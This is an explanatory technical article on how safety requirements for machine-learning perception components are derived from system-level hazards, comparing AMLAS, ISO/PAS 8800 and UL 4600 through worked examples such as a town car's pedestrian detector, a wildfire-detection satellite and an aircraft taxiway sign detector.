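# Deriving safety requirements for machine-learning components from system-level hazards

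## From a hazard to a requirement on one component

A safety requirement is a condition that a system, or one part of it, must meet so that the risk of harm stays tolerable. Engineers derive these requirements from the top down. They identify how the whole car, aircraft or insulin pump could hurt somebody, decide how much of that risk is acceptable, and then work out what each part has to do. They developed this method for software with a written specification and hardware with recorded failure rates. A machine-learning (ML) model is instead a function that a computer has fitted to examples, such as a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs boxes with labels like "pedestrian" or "car". Engineers who build such a network into a car still have to write safety requirements for it.

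### The hazard and the whole car

A self-driving car travelling through a town at up to 50 km/h has to stop when someone is on a crossing. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is the car closing on a person in its path without braking in time. A detector that misses the person could cause this hazard, and so could worn brake pads. Because the causes lie in different parts of the car, engineers first decide what the car as a whole must achieve.

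Engineers then assess how likely the hazard is and how bad the harm would be. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses this assessment to assign an integrity level from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), which determines how rigorous the development and testing must be (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). Engineers cannot decide alone how much risk the public should tolerate. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK Law Commission consultation on how safe a self-driving car should be, in which no option won a majority. The options were as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver.

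Once the developers have settled on a tolerable level of risk, they write a system safety requirement. For the town car, it might be that the car shall stop before a crossing that a person is on or about to enter, and shall fail to do so no more often than a stated rate. The SACE guidance requires this to describe behaviour visible from outside the vehicle. Developers write requirements on the brakes later, once the design includes brakes.

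The requirement holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed for. BMW's first "eyes-off" system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind it. A car for town driving needs a much wider domain that includes night, rain, parked vans and children. The car also needs a way to detect when it leaves its domain. If this check relies on a learned component, it will make errors too, a problem that the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises.

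All of this goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The top claim is about the car, the claims below it are about the parts, and the evidence at the bottom consists of test results, analyses and reviews. Each step down relies on the inference that if the parts meet their requirements, the whole meets its own.

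### Sharing the requirement out

Giving each part its share of a system safety requirement is called allocation, and it needs a picture of the parts. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a typical chain. A camera delivers images, and some pre-processing cleans and resizes them. A detector draws a box around each object and labels it. A tracker keeps a list of objects from one image to the next and estimates where each one is heading. The planner, the software that chooses the car's action, works from that list and sends commands to the brakes, accelerator and steering. (Some systems instead train one network to go straight from sensor data to driving commands, which leaves no detector to write a requirement for.)

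Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If one second passes between the first usable image of a pedestrian and full braking, and the car then slows at a gentle 3 m/s², it travels about 14 metres before it brakes and 32 metres while braking, 46 in all. The detector therefore has to pick the person out from about 50 metres away. The one second before full braking is also divided among components. The camera and detector might get 0.1 seconds, the tracker 0.4 (it waits for several images before it accepts a new object), the planner 0.1 and the brakes 0.4. If the brakes need another 0.2 seconds, either the tracker must take 0.2 seconds less or the detector must work from nearly 3 metres farther away. Allocation involves many such trade-offs, and engineers often redo it when a bought-in part falls short.

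A similar requirement appears in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), one of three published frameworks relevant to this work, along with ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. The requirement is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position. This is an allocated safety requirement, expressed in terms of people and places, and it would apply equally to a detector with no machine learning in it. The developers then restate it as ML safety requirements, using quantities they can measure on a model. The AMLAS examples include placing a feature within 5 pixels of its true position, and identifying any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose.

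The restatement also changes what the requirement applies to. The ML model is only the trained function, while the ML component also includes the pre- and post-processing and the hardware and software that run the model. A network may find every pedestrian in a folder of test images and still be useless in the car because the chip takes half a second to process each image. Testing the model alone would not reveal that delay. The distinction also affects which standard applies. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), an ordinary pre-processing step stays under ISO 26262 even when it belongs to an AI system, while the model falls under ISO/PAS 8800.

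### Misses and phantoms

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, occurs when there is a pedestrian and the detector reports none. A false positive, or phantom, occurs when the detector reports a pedestrian where there is none. Suppose testers run the town car's detector on images containing 1,000 pedestrians and get the following counts, which are invented for the example.

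| | Pedestrian there | No pedestrian there |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 960 true positives | 240 false positives |
| Detector reports nothing | 40 false negatives | not countable |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector found, which is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. Precision is the share of its reports that were right, which is 960 out of 1,200, or 80%. The last cell has no number because there is no definite way to count the places in an image without a pedestrian.

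Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each box, and developers choose the score below which the software discards a box. Lowering this threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Both matter for safety. Lower precision means that more of the detections are false, and a car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues, whose worked example is a stop-sign detector, limit false detections for that reason.

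Neither percentage shows which pedestrians the detector missed. The 40 it missed could be people far down the road or children at the kerb. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 70 is much worse than misreading it as 30.

### Why learned parts strain the chain

Deriving component requirements from hazards works for ordinary software because each step produces a written requirement. A brake controller's specification may require pressure to reach a given value within 400 milliseconds of a command, and an engineer can check the code against that requirement. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that developers can specify a component's behaviour completely and verify each refinement against the level above. Salay and colleagues point out that a training set violates this assumption because it can never contain every case.

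Little of the missing specification can be written by hand. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses almost that phrase and notes that it leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover one must be detected, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. Partial rules can help. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring that a pedestrian be under nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. But people apply such categories inconsistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are presumably easier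 to label than web pages, so the figure will not carry over, but inconsistent labelling is still a concern because the labels are the nearest thing the model has to a specification.

Hardware such as a pressure sensor can wear out or crack at an unpredictable time, which engineers call a random failure. They estimate how often this happens, give it a share of the tolerable risk, and add a spare if it would exceed that share. The standard IEC 61508 describes a systematic failure, such as one caused by a software bug, as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". The failure recurs whenever the same conditions do, so the remedy is to find the cause and remove it.

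A learned model's errors are systematic, like software bugs, but as frequent as failures of a worn part. A trained network given the same image twice will, apart from rounding differences, make the same mistake twice. Some property of the image exposes a weakness in the model, even though nothing in the car has broken. Burton, following the standard ISO 21448, calls this property a triggering condition. Developers cannot remove all such weaknesses. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre, and conclude that no current perception system can meet it with certainty. Intensive testing will always turn up violations. For everything except random hardware failures, ISO 26262 depends on fixing every identified error, a rule they find unsuitable for perception.

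Engineers disagree about whether to classify ML failures as systematic or random. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one participant argued that they are systematic, with causes in the learning process, the environment and the data. Another doubted that anything involving trillions of rounded calculations is deterministic. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) counts the model's errors toward the limit on dangerous random failures.

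That is workable, and it may be unavoidable, but a repeatable error does not behave like a worn part. One way it differs is that its rate depends on what the car encounters. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in daylight and 10% at dusk. If the car encounters 5% of its pedestrians at dusk, the overall miss rate is 1.45%. In a northern winter, with half the encounters at dusk, the rate rises to 5.5% even though the model is unchanged. Burton cautions that any measured failure rate is an approximation, because nobody knows the exact mix of inputs in a domain as open as a city.

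Errors that depend on the input can also coincide, which undermines the usual remedy of adding redundant components. Werling and colleagues consider a car with three sensors that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. The sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, giving estimated failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. Werling and colleagues first assume that the failures are independent, because camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar work differently. Under that assumption, the car fails to react about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. If instead the same encounters are hard for all three sensors, so that each sensor's failures fall within those of the next weaker one, the car fails whenever the middle sensor does. This happens about 2 times in 1,000 encounters, some 180 times as often as under independence, although each sensor's failure rate is unchanged.

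### The semantic gap

A human driver told to stop for pedestrians already knows that a child chasing a ball will probably not look, and that a figure on a poster will not step off the kerb. A requirement on a detector covers such things only if it states them. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification used to build it. They attribute the gap to an environment too varied and changeable to describe in full, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer to the system of decisions that used to rest on human judgement.

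Developers can try to get around the gap with machine learning, by showing the model what they mean instead of describing it. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because the developers must then demonstrate that the model learned what they intended. In their example, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a person could not tell apart from the first, it gives 26% for pedestrian and 67% for road sign. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes between a system's intended, specified and implemented behaviour, any of which can differ from the others.

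Safety work also tends to miss behavior that nobody specified. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car hits a pothole at full speed. If the description of the car's function does not include slowing down for bad road surfaces, the car has not malfunctioned under ISO 26262, and no safety requirement will follow. When developers discover such an omission, they usually add a function, such as a module that listens for sirens. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) still counts the semantic gap as a general challenge and objects that these additions make the vehicle more complicated without dealing with the next surprise. Even when decomposition is careful, some information always remains implicit as requirements pass from one level of design to the next, according to the SACE guidance, partly because later design decisions need detail that nobody had earlier.

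Two detectors for the town car could both meet a requirement of 90% recall but differ in how reliably the car keeps track of a pedestrian. Suppose each processes 20 images a second and finds the pedestrian in 90 of 100 images. One detector's ten misses are scattered along the approach, and the tracker bridges them easily. The other misses ten images in a row, during which the car travels 7 metres and may well drop the pedestrian from its list.

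The safety case depends on the inference that if every component meets all the requirements engineers allocated to it, the hazard is under control. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that tries to derive ML requirements systematically and keep them traceable to the system's requirements.

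## How AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 allocate safety requirements

AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 each cover a different part of deriving safety requirements from hazards. AMLAS is free guidance from the University of York for machine-learning components in any industry, mainly those trained on labelled examples before release. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case of a whole self-driving vehicle. A developer could reasonably use all three on the same car.

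### AMLAS and the pedestrian crossing

AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case, and developers go back to earlier stages when results are not good enough. They derive the requirements in Stages 1 and 2.

In Stage 1, engineers collect the system safety requirements, along with descriptions of the operating environment, the system's architecture and the component's role. They use these to write the allocated safety requirements, which must not depend on any ML technology or metric. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this stage with the 50-metre crossing requirement from the previous section.

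How much the component has to do depends on the rest of the system and its environment. If a radar without machine learning can also trigger the brakes, engineers can demand less of the camera's detector. They can make a similar allowance if a person checks its output. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the environment's effect with a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Its predictions are highly sensitive to the rules for admitting patients, which differ between hospitals and change with the number of free beds, so a requirement that makes sense in one hospital may be wrong for another.

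Stage 2 produces the ML safety requirements, which concern only the model. For the crossing, one restated requirement is that every bounding box the model produces shall be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian.

That rule covers little of the original requirement. A model that produced no boxes at all would meet it. So would a model that drew a box around only each person's head, because the rule sets no minimum size. Hawkins and colleagues add the accuracy and 5-pixel position requirements from the previous section, which close the most obvious gaps. But a limit in pixels still doesn't fully capture the original requirement for pedestrians' "correct position", because the same pixel error means a larger distance error farther away. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the car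 judges distance from the point where a person's feet touch the ground. At 50 metres, the feet appear 30 pixels below the horizon, so an error of up to 5 pixels could put the person anywhere from 43 to 60 metres away. At 10 metres, a 5-pixel error changes the estimated distance by only about 30 centimetres.

Developers using AMLAS must justify in writing how they restate the safety requirements allocated to an ML component. The justification must explain how they turned real-world concepts into measurable ones and whether they omitted any part of an allocated requirement, so it is the natural place to catch anything lost in the restatement. Developers return any omitted part, such as a deadline that depends on the hardware, to the system safety process.

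The ML safety requirements must always include performance, such as classification accuracy, and robustness, which means that the model still performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. Both must relate to the outputs that the system safety assessment identified as safety-related, so a good average score on a public benchmark is not enough. For robustness, Hawkins and colleagues suggest considering variation within the domain (such as patients of different ethnicities), variation from outside factors such as weather or sensor limits, and the technology's known failure modes. Other properties, such as how easily a person can interpret the model, count as safety requirements only if developers can link them to a safety outcome.

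Developers then check that the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the requirements they were derived from, usually through expert review or simulation. For a simulation, engineers build a stand-in for the ML component that meets the ML safety requirements, then observe how a simulated system behaves with it.

The outcome depends on how the stand-in detector's misses are distributed, as the two detectors with 90% recall in the previous section show. Scattering the misses at random is easy to program, and the simulated car would then probably stop in time. The requirement would look valid, even though it also permits the detector that misses ten images in a row. Simulating the worst behaviour that the requirement allows would be more useful, but the AMLAS instructions for this step do not call for it.

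Stage 3 of AMLAS turns the requirements into data requirements, and some of the decisions made there are safety decisions. If the model must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, someone has to decide which part of the body counts as the position. AMLAS gives the example of labelling the part closest to the roadway. A team that labelled the middle of the body would train a different detector against the same written requirement.

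### The assumption that the allocation is right

An AMLAS safety case starts from the claim that the ML component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim carries an assumption, labelled A1.1, that the system safety process has identified those requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues consider it important to show that this assumption is true, but they place the argument and evidence for it in the safety case for the whole system, not in the ML safety case.

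The town car shows the effect of that division of work. It needed 46 metres to stop, so the detector had to work from about 50. Suppose the team learns late in the project that the tracker needs 0.8 seconds, not 0.4, to accept a new object. The car now needs almost 52 metres to stop, so the 50-metre requirement is wrong. The test results in the detector's safety case are all still correct, and so is the argument from them to the top claim. Only A1.1 has failed, and the detector's developers had no duty to support it.

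Stating the assumption is still better than hiding it, because a reviewer can then question it. Stage 2 of AMLAS is also expected to uncover implicit assumptions about the system or its environment, such as how reliably a sensor delivers images. AMLAS has a rule for these, though it can only apply to assumptions that somebody notices. The team must write them into the description of the environment or turn them into additional safety requirements, which some industries call derived requirements.

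The team also has to analyse the model's outputs for failure modes that nobody foresaw at system level and report them to the system safety engineers, who may change the risk rating of a hazard. If the model could behave in an unforeseen way that contributes to a hazard, the team has to write a requirement against that behaviour.

Paterson and colleagues describe how a team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Stages 1 and 2 were a significant challenge, even with clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers working together, because the illness and the hospital setting are so uncertain. The team had to work out what would count as an unsafe treatment before they could connect the model's outputs to one.

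### What changed in the 2025 version

The journal version of AMLAS (Paterson et al., 2025) keeps A1.1 and leaves Stages 1 and 2 largely unchanged. The main change is in Stage 6, deployment.

In the 2021 version of AMLAS, developers predicted how the model would go wrong and recorded this in an erroneous behaviour log. They then had to argue that the rest of the system could tolerate those errors. For example, a pedestrian may disappear briefly behind another object. People do not vanish, so the system can ignore a disappearance that lasts only a few frames. The 2025 version instead has a deployment assumptions log, which covers the hardware, sensor type, software libraries and inputs that developers expect the model to encounter. In the worked example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision, so the team repeats its verification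 tests on that computer.

The new log is useful, but it mostly records what the model requires from its surroundings. The old log recorded which model errors the rest of the system had to tolerate, and the people who write the tracker and planner need to know that. The 2025 text still requires the wider system to recover when monitoring shows that the component is violating its requirements. But the argument no longer has a separate claim that the system can tolerate the errors developers predicted, which seems like a loss.

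The newer version does include a good example of feedback from use. A decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer was already in clinical trials and clinical use when a hazard emerged that its designers had not identified. The model could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little of the affected tissue on the map it gave to clinicians. Such a case would still count as a success under a requirement on the true-positive rate. The discovery led the team to revisit the hazard analysis that feeds Stage 1.

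Paterson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements. That is a large gap, since defining them is the main task of Stage 2.

### A wildfire satellite

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) applied all six AMLAS stages to ACTIONS, a design for eight small satellites that look for wildfires. A neural network on each satellite examines the images and sends a short text alert to the ground for the fire service to consider. An alert is about 5 kilobytes, compared with about 20 megabytes for an image.

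The system safety assessment found two hazards: the service could miss an emergency, or it could send firefighters to a false alarm. Four system safety requirements followed from these hazards, and the team restated three of them for the model.

| System safety requirement | ML safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Locate an active fire within 200 metres of its true position | Every point the model marks as fire lies less than 6 pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
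| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures | Identify 95% of the fires that meet an accepted threshold for labelling satellite images |
| Raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | Report a fire where there is none no more than 52 times a month |

Another requirement is that the model perform this well across a list of land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

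The team did not allocate the three-hour deadline to any ML component, concluding that the model does not contribute to meeting it because the time between satellite passes and the time for communication account for most of it. This is nearly true of processing speed, since a few seconds on board hardly matter against three hours. But the deadline runs from the start of the fire, and the list of conditions excludes night-time, low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. A fire that starts at ten in the evening is outside the model's scope until morning, so adding satellites would not get an alert out by one o'clock. A fire that starts small must grow before the model is required to detect it, and if the model misses it on one pass, the alert has to wait for another. Meeting the deadline therefore depends partly on the model, but no ML requirement reflects this. Responders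 have other sources of information, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, so the omission need not be dangerous.

The team derived the ML requirements on the basis that the component processes one image every five seconds, so that it keeps up as the satellite passes over the region. This timing condition appears in the rationale but not in the numbered list, where a tester would look for it. Images taken at this rate would also leave gaps, because the satellite covers 7.14 kilometres a second, or nearly 36 kilometres between images, and an image is only 32.5 kilometres along its longer side. Unless another pass covers the ground in these gaps, the model will never receive an image of it.

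The limit on false alarms has a different weakness. The ACTIONS team took the limit from FIRMS, the NASA service that already reports fires from satellite data. FIRMS detects about 5,000 wildfires a month across the United States, and about 52 of its detections are false. The team applied the same count to Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's area. A service that raised 52 false alarms a month in Oregon alone would meet the requirement and could be far worse than FIRMS, which it was supposed to match.

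Testing produced several findings that had to be dealt with at the system level. People from a different organisation chose the verification images, and the model failed on every image of an urban area, with large numbers of false detections, even though it was required to handle urban land. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the safety case must state, as a limitation of use, that the model is unsuitable for urban areas. Whoever is responsible for the whole service must then cover those areas another way.

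Later, the team simulated satellite passes over Oregon and got 921 detections. They counted 0, 27 or 96 false positives, depending on how strictly they judged ambiguous pixels. They describe the strictest result as marginally missing the limit of 52, although 96 is nearly twice that limit. The model missed at most 0.76% of fires, well within the 5% allowed.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It adapts ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

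ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to vehicle-level engineers working under the two older standards, just as AMLAS leaves it to the system safety process. The ISO specification sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO decided against detailed requirements on products or processes because AI has too many uses in cars and the technology changes too quickly.

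Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to derive AI safety requirements. It describes a general workflow, then explains how developers refine the requirements for supervised learning to manage uncertainty. This refinement includes defining the input space (the range of inputs the system has to handle) more exactly, finding ways to limit how often the outputs are inadequate, and choosing metrics and thresholds.

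Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, give a worked example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They list the inputs to the derivation as functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of the input space, desired properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. Their example is a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on a motorway. A learned module checks that the car is on a motorway. The hazard is that the system offers the feature when the car is on a similar road close to the motorway, and the driver accepts.

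The ISO 26262 analysis assigned no integrity level to this hazard because the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis found that the risk needed further assessment, since a collision could cause severe injury and the driver might not prevent it. Abbaspour and colleagues use the case to argue that developers should not exempt an AI component from safety work just because ISO 26262 assigns it no integrity level.

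Nine requirements are derived from a single one, that the car use diverse sensing to make sure it is inside its operational design domain. The module must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 metres. It must compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. The module must classify at least 99% of situations correctly, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

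The two halves of that last requirement conflict. At five classifications a second, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours, and 1% of that is 1,800. Perhaps an unbroken run of wrong answers counts as one false classification, but then the module could be wrong for six minutes straight and still comply. The car's response also depends on a confidence threshold of 0.80, but none of the nine requirements specifies how likely a classification with that score must be to be right.

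Abbaspour and colleagues present the numbers as a proof of concept, so it would be unfair to treat them as engineering values. The method for correcting the numbers is more informative. Developers start with guessed thresholds, test the module, estimate the remaining risk, and compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

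According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to link each AI safety requirement to its dataset requirements in both directions. For example, if the module has to work in fog, developers link that requirement to one for images taken in fog. If the data team cannot get enough of those images, developers can follow the link back to see which safety requirement is at risk.

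*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes an exchange between the AI system and the system around it whenever the AI system cannot meet its requirements. The cause may be a lack of suitable data, poor performance in new conditions, or too little evidence to convince an assessor. The engineers responsible for the vehicle can then restrict the conditions in which the function may operate, add a different kind of sensor or algorithm, or build in redundancy. For the module above, they might exclude fog from the permitted conditions, but the car would then need a reliable way to recognise fog.

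The same work gives an example of a design change that moves a safety requirement from one component to another. A neural network estimates how much charge is left in a car battery, and a bad estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a runaway rise in temperature. The engineers add a simple non-AI monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The strictest safety requirements can then go to the monitor, which is much easier to verify. The network is freed of safety requirements completely only if the monitor can catch every way it might fail. Here the monitor could not, so some requirements stayed with the network, covering problems such as an estimate stuck at a plausible value.

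Critics of ISO/PAS 8800 mostly object to its starting point. Werling and colleagues point out that its users need a vehicle-level risk limit that has already been broken down into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. They argue that no such breakdown exists for "eyes-off" systems like BMW's. If they are right, the specification applies only after the hardest step. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) objects that the specification states what developers must achieve but not how to verify, quantify or trace it in practice.

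The future of ISO/PAS 8800 is unclear. On 16 March 2026, ISO abandoned a preliminary proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2: General requirements* (stage 00.98). The proposal's scope statement opens with the same words as that of the 2024 document, so it was probably a plan to split the specification into parts. ISO could still revise the specification in another form. On 2 June 2026, its working group on safety and AI in vehicles began a technical report on how to apply the existing specification, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page of the German standards body, DIN. ISO's rules allow a PAS to stand for three years, with one extension of up to three more, so the committee has until about December 2027 to extend it, convert it to another type of document or withdraw it.

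### UL 4600

UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers the vehicle as a whole. UL, an American safety organisation, published the first edition in April 2020. The third edition, published in March 2023, added coverage of self-driving trucks. To conform, a developer writes a safety case and has it assessed independently.

UL 4600 consists largely of claims that the safety case has to support, with lists of prompts under each. A prompt is a topic, hazard or known mistake that the developer has to consider. Some prompts are mandatory, developers can skip others only with a good reason, and the rest are recommendations. Many come from problems that engineers have already run into, so the lists can help other teams avoid them.

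UL 4600 sets no numerical targets, such as an acceptable crash rate, a minimum recall for a pedestrian detector or a required number of test kilometres. The developer of the town car could claim that finding pedestrians in 90% of images is enough, or in 99.9%, and would have to defend either figure to the assessor. The lack of targets lets the standard cover very different vehicles and technologies. But two companies can conform with very different levels of performance, and a lot depends on how rigorously the assessor challenges their claims.

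The chapter on autonomy covers the driving software from sensing to control. For perception, developers define the categories the vehicle uses to describe the world, such as pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones. They then argue that these categories cover what the vehicle will encounter and that perception assigns them acceptably, accounting for both missed and false detections. The part on machine learning concerns the quality of training and test data, robustness to variation in the data, and changes to a model after release. In the part on planning, developers argue that the vehicle plans acceptably throughout its operational design domain.

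UL 4600 puts perception and planning in the same safety case, so an assessor can compare what the planner needs with what perception delivers. A safety case for the detector alone, like the one AMLAS produces, shows only what perception delivers. However, UL 4600 leaves the developer to choose whether to structure the argument so that what the planner needs becomes a requirement on the detector.

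Developers must also state the assumptions behind their claims, and either support those assumptions with evidence or monitor them in service through safety performance indicators. A supplier can have a component assessed before it belongs to any particular vehicle. The supplier then lists its assumptions about the future vehicle, and the vehicle's developer must check that they hold.

### The frameworks side by side

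| | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the system safety requirement? | System safety engineers, before Stage 1 | Vehicle-level engineers, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | The developer, who defends it in the safety case |
| What form does the ML requirement take? | Measurable limits on the model, always including performance and robustness | AI safety requirements with metrics and thresholds, linked to dataset requirements | A claim of acceptable performance with supporting evidence, and no set metric or number |
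| How do developers record assumptions? | As A1.1, in the description of the environment, as derived requirements, or in the 2025 deployment log | In the definition of the input space and the context of the safety argument | In the safety case, with evidence or monitoring |
| What flows back to the system level? | New failure modes, and requirements that testing the model alone cannot settle | Requirements the AI system cannot meet, and weaknesses found in operation | Evidence from service that contradicts a claim |

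A detector that misses an object in ten consecutive images could go unnoticed under AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 unless someone thought to consider repeated misses. A team using AMLAS would catch the problem if its Stage 2 simulation included long runs of misses. A team using ISO/PAS 8800 would need a safety analysis that considered how errors follow one another over time. Under UL 4600, the developer or the assessor would have to ask how long the planner can go without a detection.

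Aviation regulators settle more of the derivation in advance. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Established procedures then divide such targets among the aircraft's systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extended this approach to machine learning in a concept paper. The second issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. Applicants record the safety requirements allocated to the learned part of the system, define the conditions in which that part will operate, and trace both through to the data and the trained model. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this work into formal guidance. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint industry standard for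 the development process, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in mid-2025.

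## Performance requirements: from a tolerable hazard rate to a per-image error rate

Aviation sets numerical targets for hazards, so it is a good field for testing whether engineers can calculate a model's permitted error rate from such a target. Pai (2025) attempts this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a neural network that detects signs on taxiways. The example comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), and Pai corrects parts of their analysis. Pai writes that existing aviation guidance does not explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety target.

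### From the hazard to two lost signs in 10,000

The system detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a neural network searches each image for a sign, and a controller warns the crew if the aircraft approaches one. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out. The hazard is an aircraft entering a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or rolling onto a road.

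Because the pilot also watches for signs, Dmitriev and colleagues rated a failed alert as minor. Regulators tolerate minor failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

To divide that allowance among components, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that works down from one unwanted event to the component failures that could cause it. They assign a probability to each failure at the bottom and combine the probabilities, roughly by adding where any one failure is enough and multiplying where several have to coincide. Here the unwanted event is a malfunction of the alert, which could be caused by the cockpit warning system, a hardware fault, or a controller that received the wrong answer from the learned component. Pai keeps the original budget of 4 failures in 10,000 flights for signs that the learned component fails to report. A flight passes two No Entry signs on average, so the allowance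 for each is 2 in 10,000. Pai states this allowance per taxi operation, which fits one sign on the way out and one on the way in.

Pai has to defend putting a neural network in the fault tree because, by convention, aviation fault trees contain hardware failures with known rates and leave out software errors. Software instead gets a required level of development rigour that depends on how bad its failure would be. Pai argues that a fixed network still has a failure probability, because its errors, though repeatable, occur as often as the images that cause them.

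One of Pai's corrections matters for any learned component. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but Pai points out that an alert can be missing while all the equipment is available and running normally.

The example also assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive intact and in order, and that nothing else on the airfield looks like a No Entry sign. Pai considers only approaches where a sign is present, which excludes false alarms from the calculation, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

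### Twelve images, six detections

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The network must start finding signs from 85 metres away, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft at 6 m/s². Reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. The learned component works with 12 images in that time.

A voting rule combines the 12 results into one answer. The component confirms the sign if the network found it in at least 6 images, in any order, so seven misses are enough for the component to lose the sign.

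Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of exactly *k* misses in 12 images is then given by the binomial formula:

C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ

C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* images are missed. Summing the results for *k* from 7 to 12 gives the probability of losing the sign. With *p* at 0.1, there are 792 ways to miss exactly seven images, each with probability 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, which adds up to 4.7 in 100,000. Eight or more misses add another 0.3 in 100,000. The total of 5 in 100,000 is a quarter of the target of 2 in 10,000. The total reaches the target at *p* = 0.124, which is the limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

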